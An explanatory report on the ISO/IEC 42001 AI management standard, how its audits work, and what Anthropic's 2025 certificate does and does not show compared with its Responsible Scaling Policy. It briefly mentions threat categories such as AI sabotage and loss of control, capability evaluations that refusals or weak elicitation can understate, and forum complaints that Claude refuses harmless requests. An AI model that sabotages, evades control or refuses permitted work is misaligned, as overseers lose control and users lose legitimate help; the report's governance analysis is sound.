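# Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certification and what it shows about AI safety

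## What ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages the artificial intelligence it develops, provides or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it jointly on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). It was the first international standard of its kind, and following it is voluntary. An organisation that wants outside proof that it follows the standard hires a certification body, a firm that audits it and, if it meets the requirements, issues a certificate that lasts three years. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

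ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to pursue its aims. It has no pass mark like those in product standards. A bicycle helmet standard, for example, fixes how hard a blow the helmet must absorb, and a laboratory tests this by striking helmets. The best-known management-system standards are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 shares their clause numbers and much of their wording.

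Under 42001, an auditor therefore certifies a company's AI management system, meaning its arrangements for governing its AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that gives detailed criteria for judging the reliability, fairness or security of a single AI application. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI that controls physical machinery such as robotaxis, also distinguishes checking an organisation's conformity from evaluating the system it governs, and says that 42001 does not certify that a deployed system is safe.

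### The requirements

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is 51 pages long. The requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, fill about twelve of those pages, and most of the rest is guidance. Clause 4 covers context. A company works out what its AI systems are for, which laws, customers and competitors affect them, and what role it plays in relation to them. It also has to decide whether climate change is relevant. It then defines and documents the scope of its AI management system.

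Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to issue an AI policy, provide resources, and make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard and reporting back to them. The policy must commit the organization to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. It does not have to include any particular position on which AI is safe to build.

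Clause 6, on planning, covers the treatment of risk. Clause 7 covers support, which includes competent staff, communication and document control. Under clause 8, on operation, the company carries out the assessments it designed under clause 6. It checks itself under clause 9 through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and under clause 10 it corrects what went wrong and removes the cause. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the whole process as a Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, the usual pattern for standards of this type.

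The company begins the risk assessment by setting its own "AI risk criteria", which separate the risks it will accept from those it will not. It then designs a method for finding risks and estimating their consequences for the company, individuals and societies, as well as their likelihood where that applies. It compares the results with the criteria and ranks the risks for treatment. Designated managers then approve a treatment plan and formally accept the remaining risk.

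Neither ISO nor the auditor sets the level of acceptable risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) says that the meaning of "unacceptable" or "high" risk has to come from context, from contracts or, in the European Union, from law. A company must still include the legal requirements that apply to it and consider harm beyond its own business. But two AI developers willing to accept very different levels of catastrophic risk could both conform, as long as each had set its criteria and applied them.

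A second exercise, the AI system impact assessment, covers only effects outside the company. It considers how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the technical and social setting where people will use it. The company must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but can largely decide whether to share it with anyone outside.

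Annex A adds a list of 38 reference controls. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, and the definition carries a frank note that controls do not always have their intended effect. The controls fall under nine objectives, which Vanta's *ISO 42001 requirements*, a page from a seller of compliance software, lists as follows:

- policies related to AI
- internal organisation
- resources for AI systems
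- assessing the impacts of AI systems
- the AI system life cycle
- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI systems
- relations with third parties and customers

The individual controls are broad. A comparison table from NIST, the US standards institute, lists controls with titles such as "Assessing societal impacts of AI systems", "AI system operation and monitoring" and "External reporting".

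A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It chooses the controls its risks call for, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and may add its own. It then produces a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it applies and justifies the ones it leaves out. It can justify leaving out a control on the grounds that its own risk assessment found no need for it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, auditors examine a company's controls mainly through this document. Outsiders often do not have it. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a consultancy's study of what buyers can verify, points out that a certificate alone does not show which controls its holder excluded.

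### The audit

Before the audit, the company chooses what it will cover. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from an industry group, says the scope can be a single department. In that case, "top management" means the people who run the department, because the standard's definitions apply within the chosen scope. The certificate includes a scope statement listing the activities, products and sites that the audited system covers. Companies usually draw the scope around the services they sell, because customers are usually the ones who want the certificate, according to Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024). Schellman is the American audit firm that later certified Anthropic.

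The company also has to state its role in relation to the AI systems in scope, because the role affects which requirements and controls apply and to what extent. An "AI producer" designs, builds or trains AI systems; Schellman's examples include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An "AI provider" offers products or services that use AI. A developer that sells access to its own models is both a producer and a provider.

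The audit follows rules that apply to every kind of management system, set out in ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015). *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by the American accreditation body IAS, describes the steps. The company applies, stating the scope it wants, any outsourced processes that affect conformity, and any consultants who helped build the system. The certification body decides whether it is competent to do the audit, and determines how long the audit should take based on factors such as the company's size, complexity and risks. It names its auditors early enough for the company to object to any of them.

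Stage 1 is mostly a document review. The auditors also confirm the scope and judge whether the company is ready, including whether it has planned and begun its own internal audits and management reviews. Sigman (2025), a manager at Schellman, estimates in *ISO 42001* that this stage takes one or two days. In Stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch processes and go through records to check whether people do what the documents prescribe and whether it works. This typically takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope.

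Auditors cannot check everything, so they take samples, and their report has to say so in a disclaimer. ISO/IEC's rules for certification bodies include a note that an audit does not guarantee complete conformity. The audit is also not an audit of legal compliance, although auditors do look at whether the management system helps the company meet its legal duties.

If the company has not met a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity, citing the requirement and the evidence. They may not suggest the cause or the remedy, because they would then be reviewing their own advice. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and minor if it does not, though several minor ones on the same point can add up to a major one. The company analyses the cause and proposes a correction. The certification body must verify that the company has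 fixed any major nonconformities before it issues the certificate, but for minor ones it only has to accept the company's plan. If it cannot verify the fix for a major nonconformity within six months after stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification. The first surveillance audit follows within twelve months, and at least one takes place every calendar year until the company goes through a full recertification audit, before the three years are up. Surveillance audits are shorter and, by Sigman's account, concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls.

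### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a chatbot that answers pharmacists' questions about medicines. It requires a risk assessment of every model before release, and it released twelve models last year.

In stage 2, an auditor asks for the written rule, with its date and the name of the manager who approved it. She asks for the list of the twelve releases and picks four. For each, she asks for the completed assessment, the release record (to compare the dates), the risk criteria the assessor used, and the signature of the manager who accepted the remaining risk. She checks that the assessors had the training Larkfield requires, and asks the engineer who handles releases what happens when an assessment is late.

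If one assessment is dated nine days after the release, Larkfield has broken its own rule. The auditor records a nonconformity, probably a minor one, with the two dates as evidence. If three of the four models she picked have no assessment, the finding is major because there is serious doubt that Larkfield controls the process. She would also record a nonconformity if every form were complete but Larkfield had never set any risk criteria, because clause 6 requires them. If the only missing assessment belongs to one of the eight models she did not pick, she may never learn of it.

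Suppose all four files are in order, but in one of them the assessor rated the risk of harmful dosage advice as "low" after testing the model only in English. When asked in Spanish, the model often doubles the dose for a child. Larkfield still passes the audit, because the assessment preceded the release, followed Larkfield's method, applied its criteria and has the right signature. The auditor doesn't have to test the chatbot herself, and the standard sets no maximum error rate.

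A sharp auditor could still catch the problem. She might ask why nobody tested the language that many of the pharmacies' customers speak, since the method must be designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" and the impact assessment must consider where people use the system. She might also bring a technical expert. If the audit misses the problem, complaints from pharmacists should reach Larkfield through its own monitoring and lead to a correction, which a later surveillance audit could check. These safeguards all depend on somebody noticing the problem. The requirement that the management system be effective helps less than it seems to, because ISO/IEC defines effectiveness by how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, and Larkfield makes those plans itself.

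### Who checks the certification bodies

Anyone can issue a certificate, and Sigman recalls one organisation that claimed to be the first certified against 42001 before the final draft was out. Accreditation separates a serious certificate from that sort. In accreditation, a national body confirms that a certification body is competent to audit against a given standard. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does this in the United States, and UKAS does it in Britain. An accreditation body examines the certification body's procedures and the competence of its audit teams, watches it conduct an audit, and repeats the exercise every year. UKAS describes accreditation as confirming competence, impartiality and a consistent approach. The accreditation body does not itself audit the client's AI management system.

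The client chooses and pays the certification body, which in turn pays the accreditation body; ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page places the standard in its fee schedule. The rules for certification bodies treat the client's payment as a potential threat to impartiality. PAB's *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), the form that the Philippine accreditation body uses, lists several safeguards as questions for applicants. A certification body may not sell management-system consultancy to the clients it certifies or carry out their internal audits, and staff who have advised a client must stay off its audits for two years. These rules deal well enough with auditors reviewing their own work, but certification bodies still depend for their income on the companies they judge.

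No certification body held ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in the first nine months after the standard appeared. Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September 2024 that it was the first. A-LIGN (2024) reported its own accreditation on 23 October, having already issued its first certificate in September. The Dutch accreditation body accredited the British firm BSI in December, according to Tesseract Academy. The accreditation bodies assessed all three firms under general rules because ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for those who certify AI management systems, did not appear until July 2025.

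## The January 2025 announcement and what the certificate covers

In a short website post on 13 January, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had "achieved accredited certification" under ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI management system. The company called the certificate "independent validation" of how it handles AI risk and said it was one of the first frontier AI labs (developers of the most capable models) to get one. It said the certificate added to its earlier safety work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks.

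### What an audit can support

The claim to hold an accredited certificate is the easiest to support. Schellman Compliance, which had held its ANAB accreditation for a little under four months, issued the certificate. According to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*, before accrediting the firm, ANAB watched it audit two companies, the contract-software maker Evisort and the AI risk firm StackAware, and then visited its office to examine its procedures. Soon afterwards, Schellman had 26 clients under contract for 42001 audits.

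Anthropic also said the certificate validates that it has "implemented a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". The word "implemented" is fair, because auditors check whether people use the management system. An audit gives less support for "comprehensive", because Anthropic itself decided which activities the auditors would examine and which levels of risk it would accept.

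The company then listed four elements of the framework. Of these, an audit best supports "established roles, responsibilities and oversight", because auditors can read the appointments and interview the people who hold them. Auditors would find it harder to learn from an interview whether a manager would delay a profitable release.

Another element is policies and processes to ensure that Anthropic designs, develops and deploys its systems in an "ethical, secure and accountable manner". Auditors can confirm that management approved the policies and that staff followed them in the cases sampled, but not that the results are ethical, because the standard leaves most of a policy's content to the company. For the "transparency measures to provide appropriate information to users and stakeholders", an auditor can check that Anthropic has a process for informing people, but Anthropic largely decides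 what information is appropriate.

The certificate gives the least support to the fourth element, "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". An auditor can check that Anthropic ran the tests it planned, but the audit doesn't establish whether those tests would catch a dangerous model. Danny Manimbo, who leads Schellman's AI and ISO services, writes in *Understanding ISO 42001* (2026) that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches".

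Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, told Accounting Today that during the firm's own accreditation, the certification process at first required companies to make their algorithms transparent. Schellman objected that few companies would reveal them, and ANAB eventually agreed. This left open how an auditor who can't see proprietary information should account for bias or for false statements a model makes up. A company can evidently get the certificate without showing the auditor its algorithms, though the loss may be small for large language models, since reading the code reveals little about how a trained model behaves.

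Anthropic hoped the certificate would assure partners and the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety". Auditors look for commitment in the standard's sense, but they cannot measure how strong it would be if safety became very expensive.

Schellman is more guarded about what its certificates mean. It warns on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate issued to the law firm Steptoe that its audits are not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity that may lead to a breach, and that readers should not take the certificate as a guarantee against breaches. Steptoe's certificate is for a different standard, but 42001 audits follow the same general rules.

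### The scope

Anthropic did not name any products, models or sites in the announcement, or say whether it had left out any of the standard's 38 reference controls. It referred readers to its Trust Center, a website for compliance documents, where it had posted the certificate.

The certificate should answer most of these questions. Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, write that a client certifies "a very explicit scope", which includes the client's role, the function the AI supports, and the names of the AI systems and components. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* can be searched by company name, certificate number and standard. But attempts to open the Trust Center and to find Anthropic's entry in the directory failed, so the scope statement, the role Anthropic declared, the certificate number and the dates of issue and expiry remain unconfirmed.

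Anthropic's later statements don't fill the gap. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a questionnaire that the OECD published in April, Anthropic answered a question about its use of international standards partly by pointing to the Trust Center. Anthropic (2025) returned to the certificate in August in its Transparency Hub, a summary of its voluntary commitments. It listed external certifications among nine techniques it may use for "assessing and mitigating catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks", alongside attacks on its models by test teams and evaluations by government institutes, and said that such certifications validate its "risk frameworks". This is a bigger claim than the one in January, because it places the certificate among the company's defences against catastrophe. The claim is true only if the audited management system includes the work on catastrophic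 risk, and Anthropic did not say whether it does.

The best public clue to what the certificate covers is a help page where Anthropic lists its certifications. Anthropic says the page is about "our commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API", which developers use to build on Claude. It refers users of consumer versions, such as Claude Free and Pro, to a different article. The page lists ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001, a configuration for American health-privacy law, and SOC 2, an accountants' report on a service provider's controls. Business customers commonly ask their suppliers for these.

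This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic drew the scope around the products it sells to businesses, as companies usually do. A certificate for the whole company would also belong on a page for business customers, and Schellman tells clients they can choose a broader scope. Even a scope built around products could include the training of the underlying models, if Anthropic declared itself a producer of AI as well as a provider. Schellman's guide to AI roles calls Anthropic a producer, but it came out before the announcement and isn't firm evidence about the certificate.

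The difference matters most for models that Anthropic uses internally or has not yet released. A certificate for all of its AI development would cover the company's decisions about these models, but one limited to Claude for Work and the API might not cover them at all.

### Whether Anthropic was one of the first

No audit can support a claim about who came first, but the dates of other companies' announcements can. The main ones from that winter are:

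- **AI21 Labs**, a developer of language models, on 11 November 2024. The certificate covers its entire product portfolio, according to a summary on Plushcap, a site that digests company blogs, which also describes AI21 as the first company to achieve the certification.
- **Amazon Web Services (AWS)**, Amazon's cloud business, in November 2024. As Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, recalls, it covered four named services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. AWS also used Schellman.
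- **Google Cloud**, on 18 December 2024. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, did not list the products covered. Google Cloud now names its cloud platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- **Anthropic**, on 13 January 2025.
- **Microsoft**, on 25 March 2025, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, names a different certification body, Mastermind.

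"One of the first frontier AI labs" is therefore a fair description. AI21 was certified earlier, but it is debatable whether it counts as a frontier lab. Google develops frontier models, but its December announcement was for its cloud business, and a separate part of the company, Google DeepMind, leads the development of its Gemini models. Anthropic did not claim to be the first, though it may have been under a strict definition of a frontier lab.

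It is unclear whether OpenAI holds a 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 for its business products, but not 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* doesn't list it either. But StackPosture's *OpenAI*, an entry in an independent tracker of software suppliers, recorded a 42001 certification in June 2026 and cited that portal as its source. OpenAI's own lists deserve more weight, but they may be incomplete.

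Microsoft later obtained a 42001 certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for renting models. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* notes that the service includes OpenAI's models, so some customers use those models under a 42001 certificate. The certificate covers how Microsoft manages the service, not how OpenAI develops its models. AWS similarly tells its customers that using a certified service does not make them certified.

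Several companies have publicly stated the scope of their certification. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification*, say that IBM's certificate covers the management system behind its Granite language models. Oracle, another Schellman client, had multiple management systems certified and listed the services under them. Anthropic could have added a similarly brief statement to its announcement without revealing anything sensitive.

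### First reactions

The trade press mostly repeated what the company said. For example, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs to Achieve ISO 42001 Certification* quoted Anthropic's statement that it was one of the first and directed readers to the Trust Center.

Programmers were less polite in *Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News a few days after the announcement. Many ignored the standard and argued about whether Claude refused too many harmless requests. One commenter who had found drafts of the standard called it "incredibly vague", with no firm rules, and described it as weak scaffolding to which a company attaches its own controls. "Weak" is a matter of opinion, but the rest is close to how the standard works. Another commenter claimed that companies could get the older ISO/IEC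 27001 certificate by copying some procedures into a shared folder, though the second stage of an accredited audit should be harder to pass than that.

One user asked whether Anthropic needs to recertify for each new model. Another guessed that it doesn't, because the certificate covers the processes that govern all the models. This is essentially right. Manimbo describes the yearly surveillance audits as reviews "for system changes", so new models should come up in them, though the auditors may not look at every release.

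Schellman's certificates name the AI systems in scope, so Anthropic would have to extend the scope to cover any other product. If the certificate names "the Claude API", a new model sold through the API would probably be covered at launch. If it names particular models, Anthropic would have to update it often.

### The certificate since January 2025

The answer matters because Anthropic has replaced its models several times. The Hacker News users were discussing Claude 3.5. By April 2025 the company was referring the OECD to its documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by April 2026 it was promoting Claude Opus 4.7, and it has released newer models since. A certificate issued around the time of the announcement would run until about January 2028, so it could span all of these models.

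The certificate appears to be still in force. Anthropic still listed it on its help page on 24 November 2026, and it also appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register, in *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), which was still online on 1 December 2026. The register entry is marked "created or renewed" on 21 October 2025 and gives no scope, certificate number or expiry date. The October date may only be the day the alliance added the entry, so it is not evidence that Anthropic renewed the certificate or passed an audit that month.

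Under the normal timetable, Anthropic should have had its first surveillance audit by about January 2026. Neither its help page nor the registry entry mentions one. AWS announced that it had completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings", according to Patil. Companies have no general duty to publish these results, and a certificate that stays valid implies that the holder has kept up with its audits.

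Schellman's directory would be the place to confirm this. Under its *ISO Business Policy*, Schellman suspends clients that break the conditions of certification, treats their certificates as invalid during the suspension, and records the suspension in the directory. A help page or another organisation's register might not show the suspension.

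## How the certificate relates to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has described the relationship in two ways. In the January 2025 announcement, it said the certification "builds on" earlier work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which suggests that the two are separate. On its page of voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, Anthropic says its accredited certifications "provide independent validation of our risk frameworks". It also calls the RSP a framework for catastrophic risks on that page, so a reader could easily conclude that an outside auditor has validated the RSP.

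Anthropic has not said what it means by "validation" here. Schellman's auditors may only have read the RSP as one company document among many. They may have checked a sample of decisions to confirm that staff did what it required. Or they may have judged that its thresholds and safeguards are enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The auditors are very unlikely to have judged whether the RSP is strict enough, because under ISO/IEC 42001 each company sets its own risk criteria. They probably read the RSP if the certificate's scope includes model development, since auditors ask for a company's risk criteria and Anthropic set out its criteria for catastrophic risk in the RSP. They may then have checked some decisions against it, but nothing Anthropic has published confirms this.

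The RSP barely mentions the standard. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which was in force when the company announced the certificate, names ISO 42001 once. The standard appears in a list of security guidance that Anthropic would follow "where appropriate" to prevent theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For the same purpose, Anthropic planned to have independent people validate its risk assessments, audit a sample of its security controls, and attack its systems to find weaknesses. Of these checks, a 42001 audit most resembles the audit of sampled security controls. The latest version found, 3.4, does not mention the standard.

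### What the RSP required in January 2025

Under version 2.0, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set two capability thresholds. A model would cross the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross the second if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic was also studying cyberattacks but had not set a threshold for them.

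Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. A model met this standard if its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had risen fourfold, or if it had accumulated six months of improvements after its main training. Staff then had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. They mapped the ways someone could use it to cause harm and tested versions without safety training, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. They also forecast how far the scores might rise with further improvements.

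The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. If Anthropic could not put these or equivalent measures in place, it would withdraw the model, pause training equally capable ones or, at the extreme, delete the weights.

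Anthropic sets the acceptable level of risk under both the RSP and ISO/IEC 42001. It published its RSP thresholds, so outsiders could argue that they were too high, but a company can keep its 42001 risk criteria private. The RSP also attached specific consequences to crossing a threshold, while the standard leaves those consequences for the company to decide.

The standard covers more kinds of harm than the RSP does, such as a biased hiring tool or bad medical advice. Anthropic handles most such problems outside the RSP, for example through its rules for users.

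The certificate also involves more independent review than the policy. An outside firm audits the company every year and can suspend the certificate. Under version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic asked outside experts for feedback, but its own executives made the decision and then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The company also promised to publish key materials about its evaluations, with sensitive information removed.

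### The shortfalls of October 2024

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of the policy, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first version during the previous year, and said all four posed minimal risk. Some were breaches of procedure and others concerned the quality of the science, so they are a good test of what a management-system audit can catch.

The simplest was a missed deadline. The policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic had finished the latest round three days late. As with the late assessment in the Larkfield example, an auditor needs only the written rule and two dates to find this, and would probably record a minor nonconformity. Anthropic said the extra days improved the evaluations, which may well be true, but the auditor could record the breach without deciding whether they did.

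Anthropic had also replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing whether a model can work autonomously. On one reading of the policy, Anthropic should have updated the policy's text first. An auditor could notice that the tasks in the test records didn't match those in the policy and ask who had approved the change. The auditor would need technical help to judge Anthropic's claim that the new tasks were a better test.

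The most serious fault for safety was that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Anthropic's examples of missing techniques were chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best.

The number of attempts a tester allows can greatly change the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent and the tester can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A tester who allows only one attempt would therefore usually see the model fail at a task that an attacker willing to try twenty times would usually complete.

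If Anthropic's written method required best-of-N, an auditor could easily catch the omission by checking the test records. If the method didn't mention it, she would have to know that it should have. Anthropic had recorded the gaps in an internal report, so an auditor might have read about them. She would still have needed experience running capability evaluations to judge the company's view that it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

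The last shortfall concerned the safety margin in the first version of the RSP, which called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute so that a model would not cross a threshold before the next round of tests. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish that buffer. An auditor could see this by comparing the test plan with the policy. But Anthropic said its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence, so designing the test as required might have done little more than satisfy the policy on paper.

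Anthropic dealt with three of the four shortfalls at least partly by changing the policy. It extended the three-month interval to six months, clarified the rule about tasks and noted the problem with the buffer. For elicitation, it began tracking the gaps systematically. A 42001 auditor can accept a changed rule as a correction if the company has analysed the cause and approved the change properly. Allowing this makes sense because some rules are bad, and Anthropic argued that the short interval had led to rushed testing. But it also lets a company fix a nonconformity by loosening its own requirements.

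### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, commits the company to much less in one respect. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

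In its post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. An auditor can check whether a company acted after a model crossed a threshold, but that is of limited use if the company's own scientists can't tell whether the model has crossed it.

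*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, concludes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It adds that the commitment had always been weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund at first disliked the update, but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow.

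The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate appears to have stayed in force throughout. This is consistent with the standard, which lets a company change its risk criteria if management approves the new ones and staff apply them. But a customer who relied on the certificate alone would not have known whether Anthropic still promised to pause.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must describe the threats, the evidence about each model and the safeguards, estimate the overall risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the risks that other developers already impose, the board and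 the Trust must approve it too.

Readers therefore get the company's reasoning, which they can't get from a certificate. They also get information about internal models, which the certificate may not cover. But as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't properly assess the conclusions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

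When Anthropic commissions a review, it must choose people who know how evaluations can mislead and who have no financial interest in the company. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They see almost everything, and may criticise Anthropic in public as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the reviewers and has been able to request a review itself. It had not requested one by the time The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article about a later Risk Report in which the company disclosed failures in its safeguards.

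Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require external review but that it was piloting such reviews. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of the first Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests, but found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this".

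This is the kind of finding a 42001 audit is least likely to produce. An auditor could have confirmed that the right people approved Anthropic's report, while METR examined whether its argument was sound. METR's staff also saw nonpublic Anthropic material, and Anthropic prepared changes to the report after the review.

The RSP also requires a review that is much closer to an ISO audit. About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A certification body would be well suited to this work and could have caught the three-day delay in 2024.

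Before the rewrite, version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy already promised a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year. Williams and Freund list this among the commitments that Anthropic "maintains". AIWI, a group that campaigns for better protection of whistleblowers at AI companies, referred to an earlier "RSP review with METR" in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (December 2025). That may have been a procedural review, but Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of one under that name, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept this promise.

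### Outside checks since the certificate

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. In its post about the framework, Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with the law and keep the RSP as its voluntary policy. It did not mention ISO/IEC 42001.

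The framework now covers some harms that the RSP does not. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and references to cyberattacks from the RSP, but the framework includes all three. It also covers sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over them and, by July 2026, harmful manipulation.

A published framework gives outsiders something to judge Anthropic's conduct against, though publishing it doesn't verify anything by itself. The law requires Anthropic to publish a framework, so the company can't simply withdraw it. But it could let its ISO certificate lapse, and the public can't tell from the certificate which catastrophic risks, if any, the auditors examined.

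Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's, could verify much more. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that it was partnering with the consulting firm Accenture, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The evaluators will test models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

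A certification auditor visits for days or weeks and mostly sees decisions after the company has made them. An embedded evaluator could watch a model during training, follow the argument over whether to release it, and talk to the staff who disagree. That evaluator could much more easily learn whether a manager will delay a profitable release, and could test a model directly if a risk assessment looked too optimistic. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can also report incidents and check that a company keeps its safety commitments.

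The arrangement has its own weaknesses. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has other business with the company it will evaluate. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in it from reviewing its Risk Reports. It is unclear whether Accenture would be eligible under that rule, or whether Anthropic will apply the rule to embedded evaluators.

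Anthropic pays Schellman too, but Schellman works under published rules on impartiality and answers to an accreditation body. Embedded evaluators currently have a broader job but no comparable rules or oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what information they should see or how they should report what they find.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If the auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, they will do for catastrophic risk roughly what Schellman does for an AI management system, though developers will not be able to opt out. To find the kind of fault that METR found, the auditors would also have to judge whether the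 developer's evidence supports its conclusions.

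## What outside writers say the certificate shows

Few outside writers have commented on Anthropic's certificate. Most criticism and defence published in 2025 and 2026 concerns ISO/IEC 42001 in general, and applies to Anthropic only to the extent that its certificate is typical.

### Comments on Anthropic

Schellman's auditors certified Anthropic's management system and did not measure its model's intelligence. At least one trade outlet misread the announcement. Convergence India wrote that the certificate validated Anthropic's "training model" and that the company's system was "intelligent enough to be awarded an ISO".

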